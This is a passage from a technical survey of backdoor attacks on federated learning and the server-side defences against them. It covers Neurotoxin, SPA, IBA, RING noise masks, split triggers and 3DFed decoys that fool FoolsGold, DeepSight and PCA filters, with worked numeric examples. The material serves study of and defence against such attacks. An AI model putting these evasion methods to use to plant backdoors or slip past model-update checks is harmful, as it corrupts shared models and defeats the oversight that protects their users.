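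Suppose four parameters have gradients of 5, 0.1, −3 and 0.2 in ordinary training, and the attacker wants to change them by 1, 2, 1 and 2. If the attacker leaves alone the two parameters whose gradients are largest in magnitude, its update becomes (0, 2, 0, 2). The main purpose is to avoid the parameters that honest clients will soon change again, but this also reduces the update's norm from about 3.2 to 2.8. The attacker cannot see honest clients' gradients, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate them from the malicious client's own clean data, averaged over the rounds in which it took part.

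Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's effectiveness depends on whether the malicious clients train on the same data. If they do, they avoid roughly the same parameters. If they hold different data, as separately compromised phones would, each client changes parameters that the others avoid. For example, if four attackers each avoid a different 5% of the parameters, every parameter still receives changes from at least three of them. Honest training can then overwrite part of the backdoor again, so the backdoor doesn't last as long.

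Neurotoxin also does little to hide the attack. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary data poisoning on CIFAR-10, using a single attacker that the server sampled about ten times in 100 rounds. With no defence, Neurotoxin reached 63.8% attack success and ordinary poisoning 67.0%. Multi-Krum and FLAME held both below 1%. Honest updates are close to zero in the parameters Neurotoxin uses, so a sizeable change there may even be easier to notice.

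### Finding the layers that carry the backdoor

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own parameters. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* argued that a backdoor depends mostly on a few layers. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into the Layer Smoothing Attack in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*.

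The malicious client first trains the global model on clean data, then fine-tunes a second version on poisoned data. To find out how much each layer matters, it replaces that layer of the poisoned model with the clean version and records how far the ASR drops:

drop for layer l = ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(poisoned model with clean layer l)

The client then starts with the clean model and inserts poisoned layers one by one, beginning with the layer whose removal caused the largest drop. It stops when the hybrid's ASR reaches a chosen fraction of the fully poisoned model's. If that fraction were one half and the poisoned model scored 90%, the client would stop at 45%. This search can find layers that work only in combination, which testing each layer alone might miss.

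A poisoned layer may work badly in a clean network, because it learned to process the output of other poisoned layers. The client therefore freezes the clean layers and trains the inserted ones a little longer on poisoned data. Finally it builds the model it will send. The non-critical layers come from an average of the colluding clients' clean models, while each critical layer is

s · (fine-tuned poisoned layer) + max(0, 1 − s) · (average clean layer)

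When s is below 1, this is a blend of the two. When s is 1, it is the poisoned layer alone, and a larger s scales that layer up, much as model replacement scales up a whole update.

The averaging gives the attacker some room under checks on the whole update, because the average of several clean updates can be shorter than each of them. For example, if four clean updates are at right angles to one another and each has a squared length of 4, their average has a squared length of 1. An update's squared length is the sum of its layers' squared lengths. So if the critical layers account for little of the average's squared length, the attacker can add almost 3 units there and still send an update no longer than an honest one. A check on each layer separately would not let the attacker use length saved in other layers this way.

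Foroughi and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. With a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 89.5% of the malicious updates but only 58.6% of the honest ones. In the best runs under FLAME, the attack success rate was 97.0%, compared with 82.1% for the earlier layer-based attack and 7.2% for ordinary data poisoning. Typical results may be lower.

On a small five-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, FLAME accepted 97% of the Layer Smoothing Attack's updates and 46.5% of the earlier layer-based attack's. Yet their best ASRs were almost the same, at 66.3% and 65.6%, so getting more updates accepted barely helped the attacker. Perhaps no small group of layers can carry the backdoor alone in a network of this size.

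### Matching features instead of labels

The attacks so far all train the malicious model to give triggered images the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues argue that this leaves traces, because the model learns the trigger as a separate task with its own internal representation. Their attack, SPA, works on features, the numbers a network computes from an image just before it chooses a class. The malicious client trains its model so that triggered images have much the same features as real images of the target class, and the classifier then labels them accordingly. The client minimises

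average distance between F(x ⊕ δ) and F(z) + μ · average distance between F(x) and F₀(x)

where F gives the features in the model under training, F₀ gives those in the unaltered global model, and z is an image of the target class. The second term keeps the features of ordinary images where they were, to protect main-task accuracy. For the distance, Zhu and colleagues project both sets of features onto many random lines and measure how far the points on each line would have to move for the two sets to match.

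SPA also optimises its trigger. The attacker looks for noise that pushes the current global model's predictions towards the target class, and penalises noise that changes the direction of the features of real target-class images.

With the single attacker described above, SPA's ASR was above 98% against all six defences on CIFAR-10. It differed most clearly from A3FL under BackdoorIndicator, a detector designed to detect training on unusual inputs, where SPA reached 98.3% and A3FL 53.9%. However, when Zhu and colleagues kept the feature matching but removed the optimised trigger, SPA's ASR with no defence fell from 99.9% to 68.1%, about the same as ordinary poisoning. Most of the gain in ASR therefore comes from the trigger, though feature matching may help the update pass the defences.

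### When the trigger works on a clean model

An optimised trigger can turn an input into an adversarial example, which a model misclassifies even though nobody has tampered with the model. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's trigger reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. They describe the noise as a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning an alteration that fools a model on inputs in general. Strictly, the generator is universal rather than the noise, which differs from image to image.

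The design of IBA supports the same conclusion. Its generator has to make a clean local model misclassify 85% of images before poisoning begins, although the limit on the noise is looser at that stage. Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of only 9.5% with no attack, which is about chance for ten classes, but they presumably measured this without a trained generator.

So IBA is partly an adversarial example and partly a backdoor. To estimate how much the poisoning adds, one can apply the same trigger to a clean model and subtract that model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. If the rate rises from 60% to 100%, poisoning accounts for at most 40 percentage points, and for less if the attacker also improved the generator in the meantime.

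Dao and colleagues' tests of detectors provide another way to tell whether an attack depends on poisoning. If it does, its ASR should fall as the server rejects more malicious updates. The figures below are percentages from their CIFAR-10 runs.

| Detector | A3FL updates rejected | A3FL ASR | IBA updates rejected | IBA ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 10.3 | 99.6 | 11.1 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5 | 60.5 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
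| BackdoorIndicator | 93.5 | 17.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

A3FL's success falls steeply as detectors reject more updates, so it does depend on planting a backdoor in the model. This makes sense because its patch covers only 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels, whereas IBA can alter every pixel. Dao and colleagues conclude that both attacks defeat all the detectors, which overstates their result for A3FL under BackdoorIndicator. Still, about 87% of the updates BackdoorIndicator rejected in the A3FL run came from honest clients, so it was hardly a usable defence.

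IBA stayed at 100% even when the server rejected 99.3% of its updates. With an average of one malicious client a round for 300 rounds, about two updates would have got through. Those two may have been enough, but the attacker may not have needed them. The server sends the current global model to every client it samples, whether or not it later accepts that client's update, so the attacker can keep improving its generator on each new copy.

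If the trigger works this way, no filter on updates can stop the attack. A malicious client could send honest updates, pass every check on length, position and similarity, and still use the models it receives to design inputs that fool them.

Poisoning may still help the attacker, because it could make fainter noise work or keep the trigger working after the attacker loses access to new models. But a long-lasting trigger does not by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. A nearly converged model changes slowly, so noise tuned to a clean version might also keep working for hundreds of rounds. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tune a trigger without poisoning the model and track its attack success rate over the same period.

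Defending against the adversarial part requires making the model itself less sensitive to such noise. Dao and colleagues point out that robust aggregation rules are not designed to do this. The partial exception was Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the server's step for parameters on which clients disagree. It cut IBA's average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 60.8%, close to the level before poisoning, although the peak was still 100%. However, a model trained from scratch under this rule reached only 27.9% accuracy with no attacker present.

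The FLIP defence addresses the weakness more directly. Honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train on images containing them, so the model learns to ignore the triggers. This adds computation on every device, and it may be less effective against A3FL, whose attacker has already tuned its trigger against a model trained in much the same way.

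## Similarity checks and how colluding clients are made to differ

The four colluders in the 20-client example stay within the norm threshold, but their identical updates are easy to spot. An attacker can avoid exact copies by training each malicious client separately. Because the colluders share a goal, their updates should still be more alike than those of honest clients, and similarity checks rely on this.

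### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) built the FoolsGold defence on this premise in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. The defence targets sybils, which are extra clients that one attacker registers under false identities. To show the danger, the researchers trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added sybils that labelled 1s as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one sybil and 96.2% with two. Only one honest client held any 1s, so the two sybils outweighed it.

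An attacker who can register clients freely can do the same to any class. Fung and colleagues therefore wanted a defence that does not depend on the number of sybils. Multi-Krum requires an estimate of that number, and they say it can withstand at most 33% malicious clients.

Under FoolsGold, the server keeps a running total of each client's updates. In each round it computes the cosine similarity between these totals, concentrating on the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. If a client's total points in nearly the same direction as another's, the server lowers that client's learning rate, which shrinks its contribution to the global model. A client whose total is unlike the others keeps its full learning rate.

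Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity over distance because an attacker can change an update's length, but turning the update away from the backdoor direction weakens the attack. The length of an honest update also depends on client settings that the server doesn't control.

The running totals help because updates vary a lot from round to round. Suppose two colluders each send the same backdoor update b plus some random variation of length s, which is independent between clients and between rounds. After T rounds, the cosine similarity of their totals is about

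1 / (1 + s² / (T · |b|²))

where |b| is the length of b. If the variation is twice as long as b, the similarity is only 0.2 after one round but 0.8 after 16.

Building up a client's history takes time when the server samples clients at random. If it picks 10 of 100 clients in each round, a client needs about 160 rounds to take part 16 times. The server must also recognise each client when it returns. An attacker that can create identities freely could presumably abandon an old one and start again with an empty history.

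FoolsGold cannot defend against a lone attacker, because no other client sends similar malicious updates. It can also reduce the influence of honest clients that hold similar data, so it works best when client data differ widely, whereas position checks work best when client data are similar.

### DeepSight

DeepSight, a defence from 2022, sorts clients into groups before it rejects any. It starts with the model's output layer, which has one neuron per class. Training on images of a class changes that class's neuron most, so each neuron's share of the change shows roughly which classes a client trained on. DeepSight marks a client as suspicious if its changes fall on only a few classes, because backdoor training data push many inputs towards one target class.

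The server also compares how the returned models behave. It feeds the same random inputs to every model, so it needs no real data, and records how far each model's predictions have moved from the global model's. Clients that trained on similar data should shift the predictions in similar ways.

The server then clusters the clients by these measurements, combines the results into a single set of distances between clients, and clusters them again. According to *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), it excludes a whole cluster if the proportion of suspicious clients in it exceeds a threshold. An honest client with unusually narrow data can therefore be kept if the rest of its cluster looks normal, while a malicious client that escaped suspicion can be excluded if too many others in its cluster are suspicious.

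This should make DeepSight more effective when there are more colluders, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that pattern in *Your Privacy My Cloak* on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The server sampled 30 clients a round, and the honest clients added noise to their updates for privacy while the malicious ones did not. DeepSight accepted 73% of the malicious updates when there were two in a round, 34% when there were four and 4% when there were six. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 68.2% with two attackers to 10.7% with six.

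DeepSight failed in the same study's test on tweets, where it accepted every update. The model classified tweets as positive or negative, so it had only two output neurons. An output layer that small reveals little about what a client trained on, which may explain the failure.

### Noise masks and what they cost

The most direct way to make colluders' updates differ is to add a different perturbation, or noise mask, to each one. *3DFed* uses noise masks as one of its three evasion techniques, and *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* describes their purpose as making the attackers' models less alike. The masks change the updates that the server receives but not the trigger.

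Random masks would partly spoil the backdoor if they stayed in the average, so the attacker can choose masks that cancel. In RING, the attack that Li and colleagues propose, each colluder j draws a random vector z_j and uses the mask

n_j = z_j − (average of all the colluders' vectors)

These masks add up to zero, like the ones that protect honest clients' data in secure aggregation.

Suppose two colluders attack a model with two parameters. Let the backdoor update b be (1, 0) and the masks be (0, 1) and (0, −1). The colluders send (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Their average is still b, but each update has length 1.41, while b has length 1.

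The same thing happens with m colluders. Suppose their masks all have length |n|, add up to zero, lie at right angles to b, and are equally similar to one another. Write p for the sum of the products of matching entries of any two masks. Because the masks add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero:

m · |n|² + m(m − 1) · p = 0, so p = −|n|² / (m − 1)

The cosine similarity of any two malicious updates is then

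(|b|² − |n|² / (m − 1)) / (|b|² + |n|²)

This reaches zero when |n|² = (m − 1) · |b|², which gives each update a length of √m · |b|. Four colluders must therefore double the length of their updates to look unrelated, and nine must triple it.

They may not need to look unrelated. If the attacker only has to bring the cosine similarity down to some value c, each update needs the length

|b| · √(m / (1 + (m − 1) · c))

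In the round that Wan and colleagues examined, some pairs of honest updates had a similarity of 0.77. Four colluders could match that by making their updates about 10% longer. In a system like Bagdasaryan and colleagues', where honest updates were almost at right angles, the colluders would have to double the length of theirs. The length a mask adds therefore depends mostly on how similar the honest updates are.

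This last formula holds for any m updates with equal lengths, equal pairwise similarities and an average of b, however the attacker makes them differ. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of distributed backdoor attacks, describes one attack that keeps the sum of the malicious updates fixed while making each of them shorter. If the updates have equal lengths, the formula implies that shortening them in this way also makes them more alike.

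Making colluding updates less similar therefore shortens their combined update, which matters if the server also has a norm threshold. In the example with 20 clients and a threshold of 2, four identical updates move the global model by 0.4 units a round, while four updates of the same length at right angles to each other move it by only 0.2. If honest training undoes 10% of the accumulated progress each round, the limit on that progress drops from 4 units to 2, so the model never quite reaches a backdoor 2 units away. The attacker can recover some of the loss by tuning the trigger so that the backdoor needs a shorter update.

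The masks also cancel only if the server averages all of them. If it rejects one of four colluders, the other three contribute 3b minus the missing client's mask. For masks that bring the similarity to zero, the leftover mask is about 1.7 times as long as b and the backdoor part is three times as long as b, so most of the attack survives. Li and colleagues tested a server that discards updates at random and found that, as it discarded more, RING's ASR fell only slightly, while main-task accuracy fell more noticeably.

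FoolsGold's running totals are a bigger obstacle to masks that change every round. Over T rounds with the same colluders, fresh masks partly cancel in each client's history, and their average has a squared length of |n|² / T. Four colluders with a similarity of 0 after one round would reach about 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.88 after thirty. Each client could instead reuse the same mask, which would keep the totals dissimilar. But whenever the server sampled only some of the group, the masks would not fully cancel, and the remainder would repeatedly push the model in the same few directions.

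*3DFed* reports evading FoolsGold and DeepSight when all its techniques are used together. That result doesn't show how much the masks contributed, because the constrained training and the decoy models were also in use.

### Training the updates apart

An attacker can also train malicious models to differ by adding a penalty to the loss, as constrain-and-scale does for distance. CerP, a 2023 attack, gives all its malicious clients the same complete trigger and penalises cosine similarity between their models. Lian and colleagues group it with CoBA, a 2025 attack that also tunes the trigger while constraining the malicious models.

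CoBA's designers tested it against 15 defences, the most of any attack in the review. In their tests, the attacker controlled 20% of the clients, and the server sampled 10 of the 100 clients at random. Lian and colleagues cite a reported attack success rate above 60% after 100 rounds of honest training.

*DarkFed* (2024) makes malicious updates more similar to honest ones. Its attacker controls fake clients that have no real data for the task and train on a substitute dataset. One term in their loss limits how far the local model moves from the global model. This term comes from FedProx, an ordinary training method in which every client uses it, but here only the malicious clients do. Another term increases the similarity to honest updates so that the malicious ones do not appear as outliers.

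Imitating honest updates should help more against a position check than against FoolsGold, because fake clients that all imitate the same estimate of an honest update will resemble one another. CerP's penalty avoids this, but updates that point away from each other may also point away from the honest ones.

With training penalties, unlike cancelling masks, each client's update can carry a working backdoor without partners, and no noise is left over if the server samples only one of the colluders. However, averaging may weaken the backdoor, because the colluders have trained towards somewhat different models.

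### Splitting the trigger

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, makes the malicious clients' training data differ. The attacker divides one trigger into pieces, such as four short bars near the corner of an image, and each malicious client trains on images that carry only its own piece. At test time the attacker puts all the pieces on the image. Because each malicious client learns a different pattern, their updates should be less alike than if they all learned the full trigger.

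Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker using the full trigger. Lian and colleagues object that the split attack also has more attackers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. None of the 19 studies in their review compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger.

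The study mainly compared three versions of the attack: one attacker with the full trigger, four attackers with the full trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. The server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. Within each comparison, the versions used the same data and the same sequence of sampled clients. The study comprises 875 runs, 20 of which did not finish, over nine combinations of dataset and model.

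Adding attackers raised the ASR every time, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when they had the same opportunity to tune their training with a split or whole trigger. Each setting had only five random repetitions, so some smaller differences may be chance.

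Lian and colleagues also repeated a version of DBA's original single-shot experiment, in which four attackers send enlarged updates one after another. A hundred rounds later, the split attack's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update. Four attackers using the full trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points. One attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four full-trigger attackers, so most of DBA's apparent advantage came from the number of updates.

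Whether splitting the trigger helped depended on how the pieces were arranged. After 100 rounds of honest training on CIFAR-10, splitting lowered the ASR by 9.6 points when the bars were close together, as in the original DBA, but raised it by 16.6 points when they were in the four corners of the image. The corner version also kept a higher ASR when the server tried to reconstruct the trigger and train it away, at 58.4% against 35.4% for the complete trigger.

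Splitting did not help the updates get past the server's filters. The figures below are percentages from the CIFAR-10 runs, and both versions had four attackers. FLTrust scores each update by comparing it with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

| Defence | Full-trigger updates accepted | Split-trigger updates accepted | Full-trigger ASR | Split-trigger ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
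| Multi-Krum | 5.2 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| FLAME | 21.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 8.8 |
| FLTrust | 63.5 | 58.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |

On two simpler image sets, FLAME accepted slightly more of the split-trigger updates, but the ASR was below 2% either way. This may be because the four clients still train towards the same target class, so their updates have much in common even though their trigger patterns differ.

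Lian and colleagues did not test FoolsGold or DeepSight, and they kept the bars in the original close arrangement when they tested filters. Xie and colleagues tested DBA against FoolsGold, but they again compared several attackers with one, so it remains unclear whether splitting a trigger hides colluders from a check designed to detect collusion.

Each client in a split-trigger attack seems to plant its own small backdoor, and these backdoors partly work together. When four attackers trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with only 19% when all four trained on the full trigger. A defence can therefore appear to succeed against the full trigger while one of the pieces still works, although this did not happen in the repairs that Lian and colleagues tried.

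DBA also works less well when the server samples clients at random, as in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, because clients with different pieces of the trigger often take part in different rounds. Xie and colleagues avoided this in their multi-shot image experiments by including every attacker in every round. Overlapping pieces may reduce this weakness. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the ASR after 100 rounds of honest training was 10 to 14 points higher when each client had two neighbouring pieces instead of one.

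### Privacy noise as camouflage

A noise mask makes malicious updates longer than honest ones. This drawback largely disappears if honest clients also add noise, as they do in some forms of differential privacy. In the version Li and colleagues studied, each client limits how much any one training example can affect its update, then adds Gaussian noise before sending it. The privacy budget, ε, controls the amount of noise, with a smaller ε meaning more noise and stronger privacy.

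Li and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of updates with and without this noise. Without it, malicious updates closely resembled one another, and honest ones resembled each other moderately. When every client added noise, the cosine similarities all fell close to zero and the groups overlapped.

The noise also weakens the backdoor, especially when there are few attackers. In the MNIST tests at ε = 5, with no filter on the server, six malicious clients reached an ASR of 96.6% when they added ordinary privacy noise and almost 100% when they left it out. With two malicious clients, the noise reduced the ASR from 88.9% to 40.9%. With stronger noise, at ε = 1, the ASR for six clients fell to 77.3%.

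RING keeps the camouflage without this loss because its masks resemble privacy noise but cancel out when averaged. The table shows the ASR in per cent on MNIST with six malicious clients out of 30 and ε = 5. FreqFed is a defence that converts updates into frequencies, as audio software does with sound, and then clusters them.

| Defence | Attackers add no noise | Attackers add ordinary noise | RING |
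|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 11 | 96 | 100 |
| FLAME | 11 | 69 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| FreqFed | 100 | 12 | 100 |

Ordinary noise hid the attackers from DeepSight, which accepted every update. It hid them less well from FLAME, which accepted 37% of malicious updates and 59% of honest ones, and from FreqFed, which accepted 7% and 69%. Li and colleagues' claim that privacy noise makes existing defences ineffective is therefore too broad for this setting. At ε = 1, FreqFed separated the groups much less well, accepting 42% of malicious updates and 56% of honest ones, but the noise also lowered the model's main-task accuracy from 89% to 79% when no filter was used.

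Multi-Krum failed differently against attackers that added no noise, accepting 98% of their updates and only 42% of the honest ones. It favours updates with close neighbours, and noise had scattered all the updates except the malicious ones. A defence that treats closeness as a sign of honesty can therefore select the colluders.

Across four datasets and six defences, RING averaged an ASR of 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers that added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those that added none. The results on tweets deserve less weight, because the classifier's accuracy was mostly between 55% and 65% on a main task with two possible answers. FLAME's results on tweets also varied, favouring RING's updates under one of the ways Li and colleagues divided the data among clients and detecting them effectively under another.

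RING needs honest clients to add enough noise to mask the colluders' updates. At ε = 10, where honest clients add less, its ASR on MNIST fell to between 11% and 14% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed. It also needs several colluders in the same round. When clients were sampled at random on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed above 97% if the attacker controlled 20% of clients and ranged from 81% to 98% at 10%. At 5%, it was lower and varied more between defences.

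Li and colleagues tried adding more noise on the server to disrupt the masks. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, which is about chance for ten digits.

They also considered rejecting late updates, since colluders spend time coordinating. They estimated that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds to train and send a CIFAR-10 model, and a colluder about 6.7. That gap would be useful only if every client had the same hardware and connection. Colluders could probably also narrow the gap by generating their masks from random seeds agreed in advance, because the masks do not depend on anyone's update.

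The cancellation may be easier to detect. Two colluders must use exactly opposite masks, and MESAS, a defence that combines six statistical tests, accepted only 5% of RING's updates when there were two. It accepted 60% when there were four. But even four masks that add up to zero have a pairwise cosine similarity of −1/3, while independent noise vectors in a network with a million parameters typically have a similarity within a few thousandths of zero. If the noise is much longer than the backdoor update, a server that looked for unusually negative similarities should find these clients easily, but FoolsGold and most other similarity checks look only for updates that are too similar.

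## Dimension reduction and decoy models

A server can examine the whole batch of updates at once, rather than two at a time as similarity checks do, and look for the few directions in which the clients differ most. Several colluders pushing the model towards one backdoor should create such a direction, and their updates should differ from the other clients' updates along it. 3DFed counters this check with decoys, which are malicious updates that create an even larger difference in another direction.

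### Why a server reduces dimension

Suppose honest training changes each of 2.7 million parameters by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The distance between any two updates is then about 2.32, because it combines small differences across all the parameters. If four of 20 clients collude and add the same backdoor shift of length 0.5 to their updates, those updates lie about 2.38 from the honest ones, only 2% further than the honest ones lie from each other. A client that trained slightly longer than the others could produce a gap that size.

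The random changes point in a different direction for each client, while the backdoor shift is the same for all four colluders and so adds up. The batch therefore varies most along a direction that separates the two groups. The colluders lie about one unit from the honest clients along this direction, and the clients within each group almost coincide.

When real data is non-IID, honest clients with similar habits also send updates that share directions, so a method that finds shared directions will find theirs as well as the attackers'.

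### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find these directions. The server subtracts the average update ū from each of the n updates and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) · Σ (u_i − ū)(u_i − ū)ᵀ

Each entry of C describes how two parameters vary together across the clients. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

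C v = λ v

If v has length 1, its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the updates along v. The server keeps the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, known as the principal components. It then describes each client only by its coordinates along them, v · (u_i − ū).

For 2.7 million parameters, C would have more than seven trillion entries. The server can instead get the same coordinates from a 20 × 20 table of dot products between the centred updates, because 20 updates can differ in at most 19 directions.

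Nineteen coordinates per client preserve every distance exactly. The server loses information only when it reduces these to two or three, and the attacker can influence which ones it keeps.

### How RFLBAT works

*RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) filters out backdoored updates. The server applies PCA once to the updates in a round and keeps two components, so each client becomes a point on a plane. It then discards points that lie too far from the others, first with a cut-off of 10 and later with a stricter one of 4.

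The server also clusters the points with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Clustering doesn't show which cluster is honest, and *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) criticises clustering defences in general for this. To choose a cluster, RFLBAT computes the cosine similarity within each one, using the original updates with all their parameters. It keeps the cluster with the lowest similarity, on the same premise as FoolsGold.

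Since this choice ignores cluster size, RFLBAT can in principle work even when most clients are malicious. Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested it with 10% to 90% of clients malicious. It performed worst with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which makes the clients' data very uneven. These tests predate 3DFed and show how well RFLBAT handled attackers who had not designed their updates to evade it.

*SCFL* follows a similar sequence. It extracts features with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, then applies K-means and cosine similarity. It also clips the selected updates before averaging them.

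### What the projection assumes

RFLBAT can expose attackers in the plane only if the backdoor accounts for enough of the variance to be among the two leading components. If a share p of the clients have a backdoor shift of length b, and the others have none, the variance along that direction is

p(1 − p) · b²

This is 0.25 · b² when half the clients are malicious and 0.09 · b² when 10% or 90% are. A small group of attackers is therefore harder to expose, but it also moves the global model less.

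The outlier filter also assumes that points far from the rest are the backdoored models. An attacker can make both assumptions fail by sending some outliers on purpose.

### A worked example with 20 clients

Suppose there are 20 clients. The 16 honest ones differ along axis 1, with eight at +1 and eight at −1, and the four backdoored ones are at 2.5 on axis 2. Every other coordinate is zero. The variance is 16 / 20 = 0.8 along axis 1 and 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5² = 1.0 along axis 2. PCA keeps both axes, so the attackers are visible as a separate group.

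The attackers are not extreme outliers. The distances from one attacker to all the other clients sum to 43, compared with 27 for an honest client. But if the server runs K-means with two clusters, the best split separates the honest clients from the attackers. The average cosine similarity is −0.07 among the honest clients and 1 among the attackers, so the server keeps the honest cluster.

Two of the attackers now become decoys, at +10 and −10 on a third axis where no other client has moved. The table gives the variance along each axis at each stage.

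| Stage | Axis 1: honest differences | Axis 2: backdoor | Axis 3: decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoored clients | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two backdoored clients and two decoys | 0.80 | 0.56 | 10.00 |
| Decoys removed, variance recomputed | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0 |

With the decoys present, PCA keeps axes 3 and 1 and drops axis 2. The remaining backdoored pair are at zero on both kept axes, so they appear at the centre of the plane, between the two honest groups. Each one's distances to the other clients sum to 36, slightly less than an honest client's 38, while each decoy's sum to 201. A cut-off of four times the median would remove the decoys, but one of ten times the median would not.

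Removing the decoys does not help if the server keeps using the same plane. K-means with two clusters would put eight honest clients in one cluster and the remaining eight in the second, along with the two backdoored clients. The average similarity is 1 in the all-honest cluster but only 0.64 in the mixed one, because the backdoored updates are at right angles to the honest updates there. A server following RFLBAT's rule would therefore keep the mixed cluster and reject the eight honest clients in the other.

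The two backdoored clients would then be among the ten left, and would move the global model by 2 × 2.5 / 10 = 0.5 along axis 2. All four attackers would have moved it just as far with no defence.

The honest updates in this example are unrealistically tidy, and the result depends on the number of clusters. With three clusters, the pair would form its own cluster, but the server still couldn't identify it because every cluster would have a similarity of 1.

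Wang, Zhai and colleagues had already plotted a related effect, in which the honest clients collapsed to a single point in the projection when malicious updates were 100 times their normal size. This did no harm there because the distant points were the backdoored updates, which the server could discard. Decoys let the attacker cause the same collapse while keeping its backdoored updates near the honest ones.

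### How 3DFed uses decoys

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that colluding clients in 3DFed generate the decoys together, and that 3DFed identifies redundant neurons, which contribute little to the network's output, to make the attack harder to detect. A large change to these neurons can move a model far in parameter space while barely affecting its predictions. This would suit a decoy, since the attacker doesn't want to ruin the global model if the server accepts one.

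3DFed also adjusts the settings of its evasion techniques from round to round, using feedback from the global model. The variance formula gives an idea of how many decoys an attacker needs. Suppose q of the n clients carry a backdoor shift of length b, and t decoys lie in equal numbers at +d and −d along one other axis. The decoys' axis has more variance than the backdoor's when

t · d² > q · (1 − q/n) · b²

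In the example, q = 2, n = 20 and b = 2.5, so two decoys take the second place in the projection if d is greater than 2.37. They can therefore be slightly shorter than the backdoored updates. Longer decoys can hide more backdoored clients but are easier to notice.

Norm clipping before the projection would not fix this. If the server shortens the decoys and the backdoored pair to the same length M, the variances become 0.1 · M² for the decoys and 0.09 · M² for the pair. The decoys still have the larger variance because they lie on opposite sides of the average, whereas the pair shift the average towards themselves. The projection still keeps axes 1 and 3 as long as honest updates keep their length of 1.

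*3DFed* also reports evading RFLBAT, but again with all its techniques in use at once. Wan and colleagues hint at how much the decoys contribute. They projected one round's updates onto two components, with four 3DFed clients among 20, and found the backdoored updates indistinguishable from the honest ones. They describe the decoys as outliers that make backdoored updates look harmless by comparison, but extreme decoys among those four clients should have been easy to see in the plot. Constrained training may account for much of the overlap by keeping the malicious updates close to the honest ones.

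### What decoys cost the attacker

A client that sends a decoy doesn't help to plant the backdoor. In the example, four backdoored clients move the global model by 0.5 units along the backdoor direction under plain averaging. If two of them send decoys instead, and the server removes those decoys and averages everyone else, the other two move the model by 2 × 2.5 / 18 = 0.28 units. The attacker loses almost half its influence, and honest training has less to undo each round.

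This may still benefit the attacker. If the server rejects two decoys but accepts two backdoored updates and every honest one, its true positive rate is 50% and its false positive rate is zero. Those figures make the defence look precise but incomplete, even though it has blocked none of the backdoored updates.

Other defences can also let an attack succeed after rejecting some of its clients. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* tests 3DFed against FLShield, a defence that clusters models by cosine distance. The attacker's models ended up in different clusters, and in most rounds FLShield removed only some of them. The rest were enough to plant the backdoor. The paper attributes this to 3DFed's constrained loss and noise masks, not its decoys.

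Decoys would be harder to sustain if the server recorded which clients it had rejected and stopped sampling them. The attacker would then lose those clients for good, and would need either a large supply of clients or new identities. The server's operator would need to be confident in the filter, since the server would also permanently exclude any honest client rejected for unusual data.

Decoys don't necessarily harm the model if the server accepts them. Two decoys at +10 and −10 cancel in the average, much as noise masks do. If the server rejects only one, the other moves the model by more than half a unit along the decoy axis. Placing decoys in redundant neurons can reduce the harm from this shift.

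### Attacks that may not need decoys

Zeng and colleagues argue that dimension reduction relies on the strong assumption that backdoored and honest models are clearly separable. They tested an attack whose colluders alternate between honest and poisoned training. On MNIST, with 100 clients and ten sampled per round, three attackers poisoned five rounds and trained honestly for a few rounds in between. The attack success rate rose to 92% over the first four poisoned rounds and settled at about 94%.

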